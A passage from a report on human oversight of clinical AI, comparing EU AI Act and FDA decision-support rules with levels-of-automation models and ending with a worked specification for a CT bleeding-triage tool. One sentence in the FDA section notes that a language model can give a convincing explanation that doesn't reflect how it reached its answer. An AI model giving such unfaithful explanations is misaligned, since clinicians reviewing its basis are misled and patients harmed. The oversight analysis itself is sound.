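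The right is also hard to use. A patient can't object to software she doesn't know about, and van Kolfschooten finds it unclear whether clinicians must disclose every use of AI. The AI Act does little to fix this. Its duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them applies only to the Act's list of sensitive uses, and its right to an explanation excludes medical devices. A patient who does refuse has no guarantee that the hospital can offer the same care without AI.

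### The American test: can the clinician check the basis?

In the US, whether software is a medical device largely determines what its maker has to prove. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition. The FDA explains the exemption in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that doesn't bind companies or courts. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions in the statute:

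1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

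Because the mammography, retinal and ECG software in the earlier sections processes images or signals, all of it is a device, however carefully a clinician reviews the output. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. The independent-review condition therefore matters most for programs that use the patient's record to advise a clinician, as AI Consult does at Penda.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text, sets out what the FDA recommends that makers disclose. They should tell the clinician which inputs the software uses, how it works in general, which data its developers used and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also be able to see whether any information was missing or unexpected for each patient. One example in the guidance is a program that uses the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram.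 Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and it isn't for urgent decisions. It is still a device, because the clinician can't find out which facts it took from the record or which mattered most.

FDA officials said at a March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a language model can meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. This standard is demanding because a model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The officials had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would show that clinicians can review the basis for an answer. A maker can therefore base its argument for meeting the condition largely on what the screen and labelling disclose, without measuring whether anyone catches an error.

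### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on 29 January.

Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the condition about recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions, the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this gives developers the same result as an exemption, while the FDA can still change its mind. It also raises concerns for patients if risk scores and likely diagnoses reach clinicians this way without proper validation.

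One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The example exposes a weakness in the policy, because the clinician should judge whether only one antibiotic is appropriate, but she can't tell from a screen showing one name whether there was another option. The guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate.

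The FDA also now counts time-critical use against software under the condition about independent review, instead of the one about recommendations. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't examine the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect, since urgent software was already a device. But the new leniency applies only to failures of the condition about recommendations. Urgent software also fails independent review, so it can't benefit.

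Urgency has no fixed cut-off. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can benefit from the leniency, while software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours can't. At the briefing, officials said some predictions about the next 24 hours might still leave enough time for review. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device under the guidance.

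### Where the 2000 model draws the line

This report classes a list of options as level 2 or 3 and a single recommendation as level 4. In 2022, the FDA's limit for exempt software was just below level 4. Since January 2026, level 4 software can also go unregulated in practice if there is time to check its output. Level 4 is also the upper limit for high-risk decisions in the 2000 model, but that limit is based on how much harm an error could do, while the FDA's conditions give more weight to the time available for checking. For example, a ranked list of chemotherapy drugs can be exempt, although a wrong choice could be fatal, because an oncologist has time to read the studies behind it.

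The larger difference is that Article 14 and the FDA's independent-review condition describe what a reviewer must be able to do, while in the model, automation itself can wear down those abilities once it is in use. The Polish colonoscopy study may be an example of this. Article 26 requires continuing competence and monitoring, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseer still catches errors.

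### One urgent recommendation under each set of rules

One of the FDA's examples involves digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. The software reads a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of digoxin from the record and indicates the antidote if the patient is at high risk. The classifications under the EU rules and the IEEE model are this report's own.

| Rule | Result |
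|---|---|
| US exemption | A device, because the software gives a specific treatment and the decision is urgent |
| AI Act | Probably high-risk, with Articles 14 and 26 applying from August 2028 |
| GDPR Article 22 | Outside it if the physician really decides; open to dispute if she always follows the software |
| 2000 model | Level 4, at the upper bound for a high-risk decision |

In the US, the maker couldn't escape regulation by arguing that the antidote is the only appropriate treatment, or by listing several treatments, because the physician still wouldn't have time for an independent review. But a program that only flags a low potassium level when someone prescribes digoxin can be exempt, because the prescriber can check the level at a glance.

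Neither FDA device regulation nor the EU AI Act gives the physician more time to review a recommendation. Classifying software as a medical device makes its manufacturer accountable to the FDA for the product. The AI Act requires that the physician be able to disregard the recommendation, and she can, but she may have only a few minutes to find a reason to do so.

The model allows the product as long as the physician chooses the treatment and orders it herself. It also gives the designer grounds to choose a lower level of automation. The model's exception for decisions needed faster than a human can make them doesn't apply, because a physician can act within minutes, even if she can't review a clinical study in that time. She can check two or three facts, so the screen should put those first. For instance, a blood sample taken soon after a dose can show a misleadingly high digoxin level.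 If the screen shows the times of the last dose and the sample beside the result, she can spot this in seconds.

If the hospital then adds a button that orders the antidote with one click, the system moves to level 5, above the model's bound. Its legal classification stays the same, because it was already a device in the US and probably high-risk in the EU.

### Who carries the burden

Critics object that rules like these shift blame onto the clinician. Because she has the formal power to reject the output, an error looks like her failure, even if she had only a minute to find it and no access to the data behind it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective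 Altruism Forum, raises the problem of complacency with accurate systems and says that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems. The adopted text does name automation bias, although that alone doesn't solve the problem.

Article 14 requires the provider to make the system possible to oversee, and Article 26 requires the hospital to choose, train and support the overseer. Neither Article puts these duties on the individual clinician. According to Dennstädt and colleagues, either the provider or the hospital can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. A physician who has a minute to review each draft could cite Article 26 against her employer. In Medical Device Network, an expert named Gilbert argues that medical devices need the requirements of Article 14 and that the EU shouldn't leave them in "prolonged hiatus".

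The reply is correct about whom the Act addresses, but organisations may be able to meet much of what it requires with paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes organisations that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. In an EU survey that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The Act doesn't settle who pays when a patient sues, so a physician may still be sued when the hospital broke its duty to support her.

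In the US, the objection is stronger for exempt software. The maker has to disclose enough for independent review, but the FDA doesn't assess whether the software works, because it falls outside the device definition. The exemption also doesn't require the hospital to give anyone time for the review. The main safeguard is then the clinician's own check, and the rules are based on the assumption that she carries it out.

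Under European law, the provider can make the duty more concrete by specifying oversight measures in the instructions for use, which the hospital must follow. The instructions could set a maximum number of cases per reviewer per hour, or require regular tests in which reviewers must catch a minimum share of planted errors. A hospital that ignored these measures would be in breach, however it had assigned responsibility for oversight. Providers have little commercial reason to include them, because they make the product look slower and more expensive, so notified bodies or the technical standards under the Act would probably have to require them.

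## What the levels leave out of clinical work

European and American rules refer to an overseer or a health care professional, and the ten-level scale refers only to "the human". These terms don't specify who that person is, whether she has already formed a view of the patient, or how many other cases she has waiting. Two systems at the same level can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect patients.

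### Same level, different protection

Each row of the next table compares two arrangements at one decision level. The pairings and the coding are this report's own.

| What the level omits | Level | One arrangement | Another at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the output | 4 | At Penda, the clinician who examined the patient | At Duke, a nurse who has to phone the physician |
| Order of judgements | 4 | PRAIM's "normal" label, before the radiologist reads | PRAIM's alert, after she has read |
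| Time available | 7 | A physician checks a Utah renewal the same afternoon | A physician checks it a week later |
| Work created elsewhere | 7 | In the US trial, IDx-DR gave 96% of patients a result | At Karlsburg, more than a third of patients got none |
| How much people review | 7 | In a Thai study, specialists read every retinal image afterwards | In ordinary use of IDx-DR, nobody rereads the negatives |
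| Drift from the design | 4 | A radiologist reads an unflagged scan as carefully as any other | She treats the missing stroke alert as an all-clear |

How much each omission matters depends on the level. At levels 4 and 5, a person judges the output before anything happens, so protection against errors depends mostly on who that person is, what they have already concluded and how much time they have. From level 7 upwards, the software acts first, so protection depends on whether anyone finds the error and how soon.

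To correct a wrong output, a person needs evidence to check it against and the authority to reject it. Penda's clinician has both, whereas Duke divided them between a nurse and an attending physician. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar choice for designers planning highly automated nuclear plants, who must decide whether one crew member deals with the automation or the whole crew does so openly. They found no useful guidance on this in the research on levels of automation.

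The order of judgements matters only if a person makes her own. Nobody at a retinal screening clinic reads the photographs, so there is no order to record. In breast screening and at Penda, the order affects whether the patient gets a second independent opinion.

Time matters in clinical work, both in how many minutes a reviewer can spend on a case and in how long a mistake takes to cause harm. Only level 6 of the ten levels mentions time.

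Even fully automated tasks leave some work for people. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend measuring this work, especially when software acts before anyone reviews it. In Utah, physicians had to handle the 28% of requests that the software escalated. In Thailand, some of the extra work fell on patients, who had to travel to another clinic when the software rejected their photographs, and a hospital that counted only its staff's hours would miss those trips.

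Some errors are also easier to discover than others. A screening programme eventually counts many of the breast cancers it missed as interval cancers, but a refill service may never learn that it has harmed a patient.

A level usually describes the intended design, but use of the software changes after it goes live. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn that conventional safety surveillance looks for separate adverse events and can miss a gradual decline. Performance figures can also fall because the software is working. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, fewer flagged patients deteriorate, and the model can look less accurate.

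Automation can also slowly erode skill. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) describes this in driving, where automation takes over common, minor hazards first. Drivers then get less practice, and may become worse at handling moderate hazards before engineers can automate those too. Something similar could happen to physicians if refill software handled all the easy prescriptions and passed them only the difficult ones.

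### Does automation replace work or change it?

An old way to divide work between people and machines is to list what each does better and assign tasks accordingly. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that such lists can't improve coordination between the two. The lists treat a machine as a substitute for a person at one task, but automation transforms the practice around the task and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

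The sepsis programme at Duke fits their argument well. Nurses took on a new job that included reading records, choosing when to phone and dealing with physicians they hardly knew. If the software had simply replaced the work of watching for sepsis, the hospital would have had less work and otherwise the same routine.

The claim that automation changes human work rather than replacing it fits retinal screening less well. In the Bangladesh trial, the whole gain in completed visits came from patients whose negative result meant they didn't need to see a specialist. Software usefully replaced the specialist, at least for those visits, though the work also changed because staff still had to photograph the patients.

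Parasuraman and colleagues had already written in 2000 that automation changes human activity, often in ways its designers did not intend. Their four primary criteria all concern such changes. But a designer who applies those criteria only to the person making the decision will overlook changes to other people's work. At Duke, she might find that the attending physician's workload rose slightly with no loss of skill, and never consider the nurse. The criticism therefore applies fully to the lists but only partly to the 2000 model.

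### People and machines that need each other's work

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to using levels of autonomy as the benchmark for machine performance and the criterion for dividing tasks. They make interdependence central instead, the ways people and machines rely on each other during shared work. A table of who does what can be correct and still omit what people and machines need from each other.

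At Penda, AI Consult suggests changes and the clinician decides, but each also depends on the other for timely information. The software can comment only on what she has written, so it may miss the problem if she leaves out a symptom. If its comment arrives after she has explained her plan to the patient, she may not use it.

One opinion can also look like two when an alert depends on the physician's judgment. A Sepsis Watch alert, for example, partly reflected the physician's own suspicion of infection. Coding the alert at level 4 does not record this dependence.

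This criticism does apply to the 2000 model, because the model rates each stage separately and does not cover interactions between people, or between a person and the software. The method allows for some dependence between stages, since the designer of the anaesthesia system had to reconsider its display when the decision level changed, but it does not prompt her to look for dependence between colleagues.

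Neelam Naikar, whose work Kaber summarises, similarly distinguishes who does a task from who can do it. A chart of assigned tasks at Duke would have shown the rapid response nurse passing on alerts, but not that she could read the full record first, because nobody had assigned her that task.

### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the ten-level list has led designers to assume that more automation must mean less human control. He treats these as separate axes and recommends high levels of both for complex, poorly understood tasks. He accepts low human control when no one has time to intervene, as with a pacemaker or an airbag. He also warns against too much human control. Aircraft, for example, have interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust before touchdown.

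PRAIM's safety net supports his main point, because the software did a full analysis and the radiologist could still reject its alarm. The four-stage profile can represent this arrangement well by assigning a high level to analysis and level 4 to the decision to recall, which a single line from manual to automatic can't do.

Shneiderman claims that even with four stages, the model still implies that full automation is the goal. This is unfair to the 2000 paper, which recommends no more than level 4 for high-risk decisions. His criticism is stronger within the decision stage, where the level doesn't show how much control people keep after the software has acted. Software that reorders a list of scans and software that sends a patient home with a negative result are both at level 7, but a radiologist can open a different scan first, while a wrong result may go unnoticed for a year.

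His own control axis is hard to measure. Physicians reviewing guardrailed AMIE's drafts nominally had a great deal of control, but their edits worsened the diagnoses more often than they improved them. A designer would need to measure what people accomplish with their control before rating it high.

Critics of levels also disagree about what should replace them. Shneiderman attributes to Johnson the idea that computers can be teammates or "co-active partners". He rejects it and thinks designers should clarify human responsibility instead. A hospital can study how staff and software depend on each other without settling this dispute, since only the staff can be held responsible for what happens to a patient.

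### Vague levels and missing responsibility

Kaber called for fuller descriptions of levels in a 2018 paper that opened a journal's special issue on models of human–automation interaction. As an example, he used the car industry's scale to explain how each level's division of tasks would affect a driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong. He also noted the objection that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

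The third phase of the Utah pilot shows both problems. No single level describes it, and a patient who knew it was level 7 or level 8 still would not know whether the physician named on her prescription had read her case.

Fuller descriptions would make the levels less vague, but someone has to collect the data for them. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers ever will. They quote a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need a lot of human performance data, which did not exist and probably never would. A hospital would need data on only its own staff and one product, which is easier to collect. It could describe level 5 for its draft messages by recording how long physicians spend on each one and what share of deliberately planted errors they correct.

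### How far the defence goes

One defence of the ten levels is that critics expect too much of them. Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, in O'Reilly's online edition, notes that the 1978 work was never intended to provide guidance on using the levels in design. This defence applies to the original list but not to the 2000 model, which does offer such guidance, though only as a starting point that leaves room for judgement.

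The model's four separate stages are a better defence, because they address the complaint that a single number hides too much. The next table gives this report's assessment of how well this defence holds.

| Criticism | Does it apply to a single number? | Does it apply to the 2000 model? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation changes work | Yes | Partly, because the model considers effects on the operator but not on colleagues |
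| People and machines depend on each other | Yes | Yes |
| Automation and human control can both be high | Yes | Partly, because one decision level can cover very different degrees of control |
| Levels are vague and omit responsibility | Yes | Yes, although a designer can add the details |

Each of these criticisms makes it hard to justify reducing a system to a single number. The four-stage model still works for describing what the software does, but hospitals need other methods to describe how people work with it. Kaber similarly suggests using levels while designers are forming the concept and, during detailed design, testing and operation, using methods that study how people and machines coordinate.

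### What the alternatives add

In interdependence analysis, designers break a job into tasks and ask, for each one, who could perform it, who could help, and what each of them would need to see or be able to change. They also separate help that is essential from help that only makes the work more reliable. Designers using this method would have recorded the nurse's ability to read the chart as optional support for the attending. Kaber notes that the method requires data on the planned workflow and on what each person and machine can do, so a team can't complete it from the vendor's marketing material alone.

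Patient-safety researchers often use work-system models, which cover more of a tool's surroundings. One well-known example, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, was published by Pascale Carayon and colleagues in 2006. It covers people, tasks, tools, the organisation and the physical environment together, and links their effects on the process of care to outcomes for patients and staff. In the Thai clinics, using it would have drawn attention to the poor light, the queues and the slow connection. It has no rule for choosing a level of automation, so it complements the 2000 model but can't replace it.

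Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the task from its oversight. The task layer consists of the job, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has its own task, staff, technology and organisation, and Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing it into at least three parts:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects a report.
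- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining or a change in the workflow.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties.

One person can work in both layers. A radiologist who uses a program and also reports its recurring errors is both doing the task and overseeing it, and needs time for both. In retinal screening with IDx-DR, no one oversees the readings in real time, so systemic oversight has to provide most of the protection.

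The framework also helps to explain why oversight fails. Under it, an overseer can monitor a system only if she has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she must be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, and the action must be feasible at that moment. The physicians in Biro's experiment had the patient's message in front of them but often missed the error in the draft. The nurse at Duke noticed the alert but had no authority to treat the patient. Better highlighting might help the physicians but not the nurse.

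Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, propose a rubric for robots and AI in clinical care. It asks for four linked descriptions:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
- what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

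The third and fourth descriptions cover much of what the ten levels omit. Wu and colleagues then summarise each system as having low, assistant, task-based or high autonomy, which again leaves out some of this information. They give AI triage of images as an example of assistant autonomy, where a person must confirm the output before any consequential action. But software that reorders a reading list by itself delays the reading of some scans before anyone confirms its output. Readers could see this from the four descriptions but not from the label "assistant".

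The rubric also lists measures for testing systems at each level. These include false alarms and workload for assistant systems, and how often exceptions occur and whether the system escalates the right cases for highly autonomous ones. The list is useful to a hospital that has so far measured only diagnostic accuracy.

### Do these methods make systems safer?

None of these sources reports a comparison in which an alternative led to a safer clinical system than the 2000 model did. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. This shows that the template can expose a weakness on paper, but not that an organisation would fix it or that fewer people would be harmed.

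The others have no stronger support. Wu and colleagues present their rubric in a narrative review without testing it. Shneiderman argues from examples, and Kaber says some newer design methods are still under development. Researchers have at least tested levels of automation in controlled experiments, though most participants were students.

A hospital still has good reason to collect the facts these methods require. It can know without a trial of a framework that sending ten times as many patients to a specialist can overwhelm her clinic. But it is unproven whether a long template makes staff find and solve such problems more often than a short checklist would. Templates also take time, and a busy department may copy the vendor's answers.

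Researchers could test this by giving several design teams the same software and hospital ward. Some teams would use only the four-stage profile, while others would add an interdependence analysis or the oversight template. Clinicians who hadn't taken part in the design work would use each design in a simulation, and the researchers would compare how many planted errors the clinicians caught and how long they took.

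### A specification for one triage tool

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to use software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. At night, one radiologist reads the scans for all the hospitals. Gaube and colleagues use a similar tool as an example, but the arrangement and numbers here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the software does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Receives every new head scan and leaves the images unchanged | High |
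| Information analysis | Estimates the probability of bleeding | High |
| Decision selection (which scan comes next?) | Flags suspicious scans and moves them to the top of the list | Level 7 |
| Action implementation | Reorders the list; the radiologist reads the scans and makes the diagnosis | Automatic for the list, manual for the diagnosis |

A designer using the 2000 model would question level 7 here, because a patient can die if a reading is late. She can't judge the risk from the profile alone, because the risk depends on the queue.

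Fifty scans arrive during a ten-hour night, and each takes 12 minutes to read. The radiologist keeps pace but usually has ten scans waiting, so a new scan normally waits two hours. In a month of 1,500 scans, 120 show bleeding. The software flags 108 of these, misses 12, and also flags 69 scans without bleeding.

A flagged scan usually waits no more than 12 minutes. While an unflagged scan waits two hours, ten more arrive, and on average slightly more than one is flagged and moved to the front. This makes the unflagged scan wait about 15 minutes longer than it would without the software. Over the month, 108 patients with bleeding get a reading nearly two hours earlier, and 12 get one about 15 minutes later. This looks like a good exchange, provided someone can rescue a patient whose scan has no flag.

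The hospitals would have to add the following facts to the profile before anyone could judge the oversight.

| Fact | Entry for this tool | What the hospitals monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the output | Only the radiologist sees the flags | Patients sent home before her report |
| Who can override it | She can open any scan; an emergency physician can phone to move one up | Phone requests, and how long those scans then wait |
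| Order of judgements | She sees the flag before she reads | Bleeding she overlooks in unflagged test scans |
| Time available | 12 minutes a scan; a second radiologist joins if the wait exceeds two and a half hours | The longest wait each night |
| Work created elsewhere | About six flags a night, two of them false | Interruptions, and delays to other scans |
| Review | A senior radiologist examines every disagreement between flag and report | Errors by the software and by the radiologist |
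| Changes in use | A clinical safety officer can suspend the software | Flags per 100 scans; test results after each update |

The emergency physician's phone call is important because the software has only the images, and she may know that a patient on blood thinners is becoming confused. Because the flags don't appear on her screen, she can't prepare for a likely bleed before the radiologist calls. But if she could see them, she might take a missing flag as permission to send someone home. The hospitals can check whether this happens by counting patients who leave before the radiologist's report.

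Because the radiologist reads every scan, most of the software's misses will appear as disagreements between its flags and her reports. The senior radiologist shouldn't assume the report is always right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers.

Bleeding that both the software and the radiologist miss is harder to find. Suppose she normally overlooks one of the 12 unflagged bleeds each month, but three once she has learned to rely on the flags. A colleague who reread a random 100 of the 1,323 unflagged scans each month would expect to find about one overlooked bleed a year in the first case and three in the second, and the hospitals could hardly tell such small numbers apart.

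A set of 60 old scans with bleeding that the software failed to flag would be more informative. At the same rates, the night radiologists would overlook about five of them in the first case and 15 in the second. They should read the test scans outside the live list so that the test doesn't delay care for any patient. However, they may read more carefully when they know it is a test.

Before showing anyone the flags, the hospitals could run the software for a month and compare its output with the radiologists' reports. They would learn how many flags to expect and which kinds of bleeding the software misses. They would still need the test scans afterwards to learn how radiologists behave when they can see the flags.

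The same software may not be worth using during the day. If three radiologists are on duty and read nearly every scan within ten minutes, moving a scan to the top of the list saves little time, but a missing flag can still make a reader less careful. The hospitals would probably do better to turn the flags off each morning.
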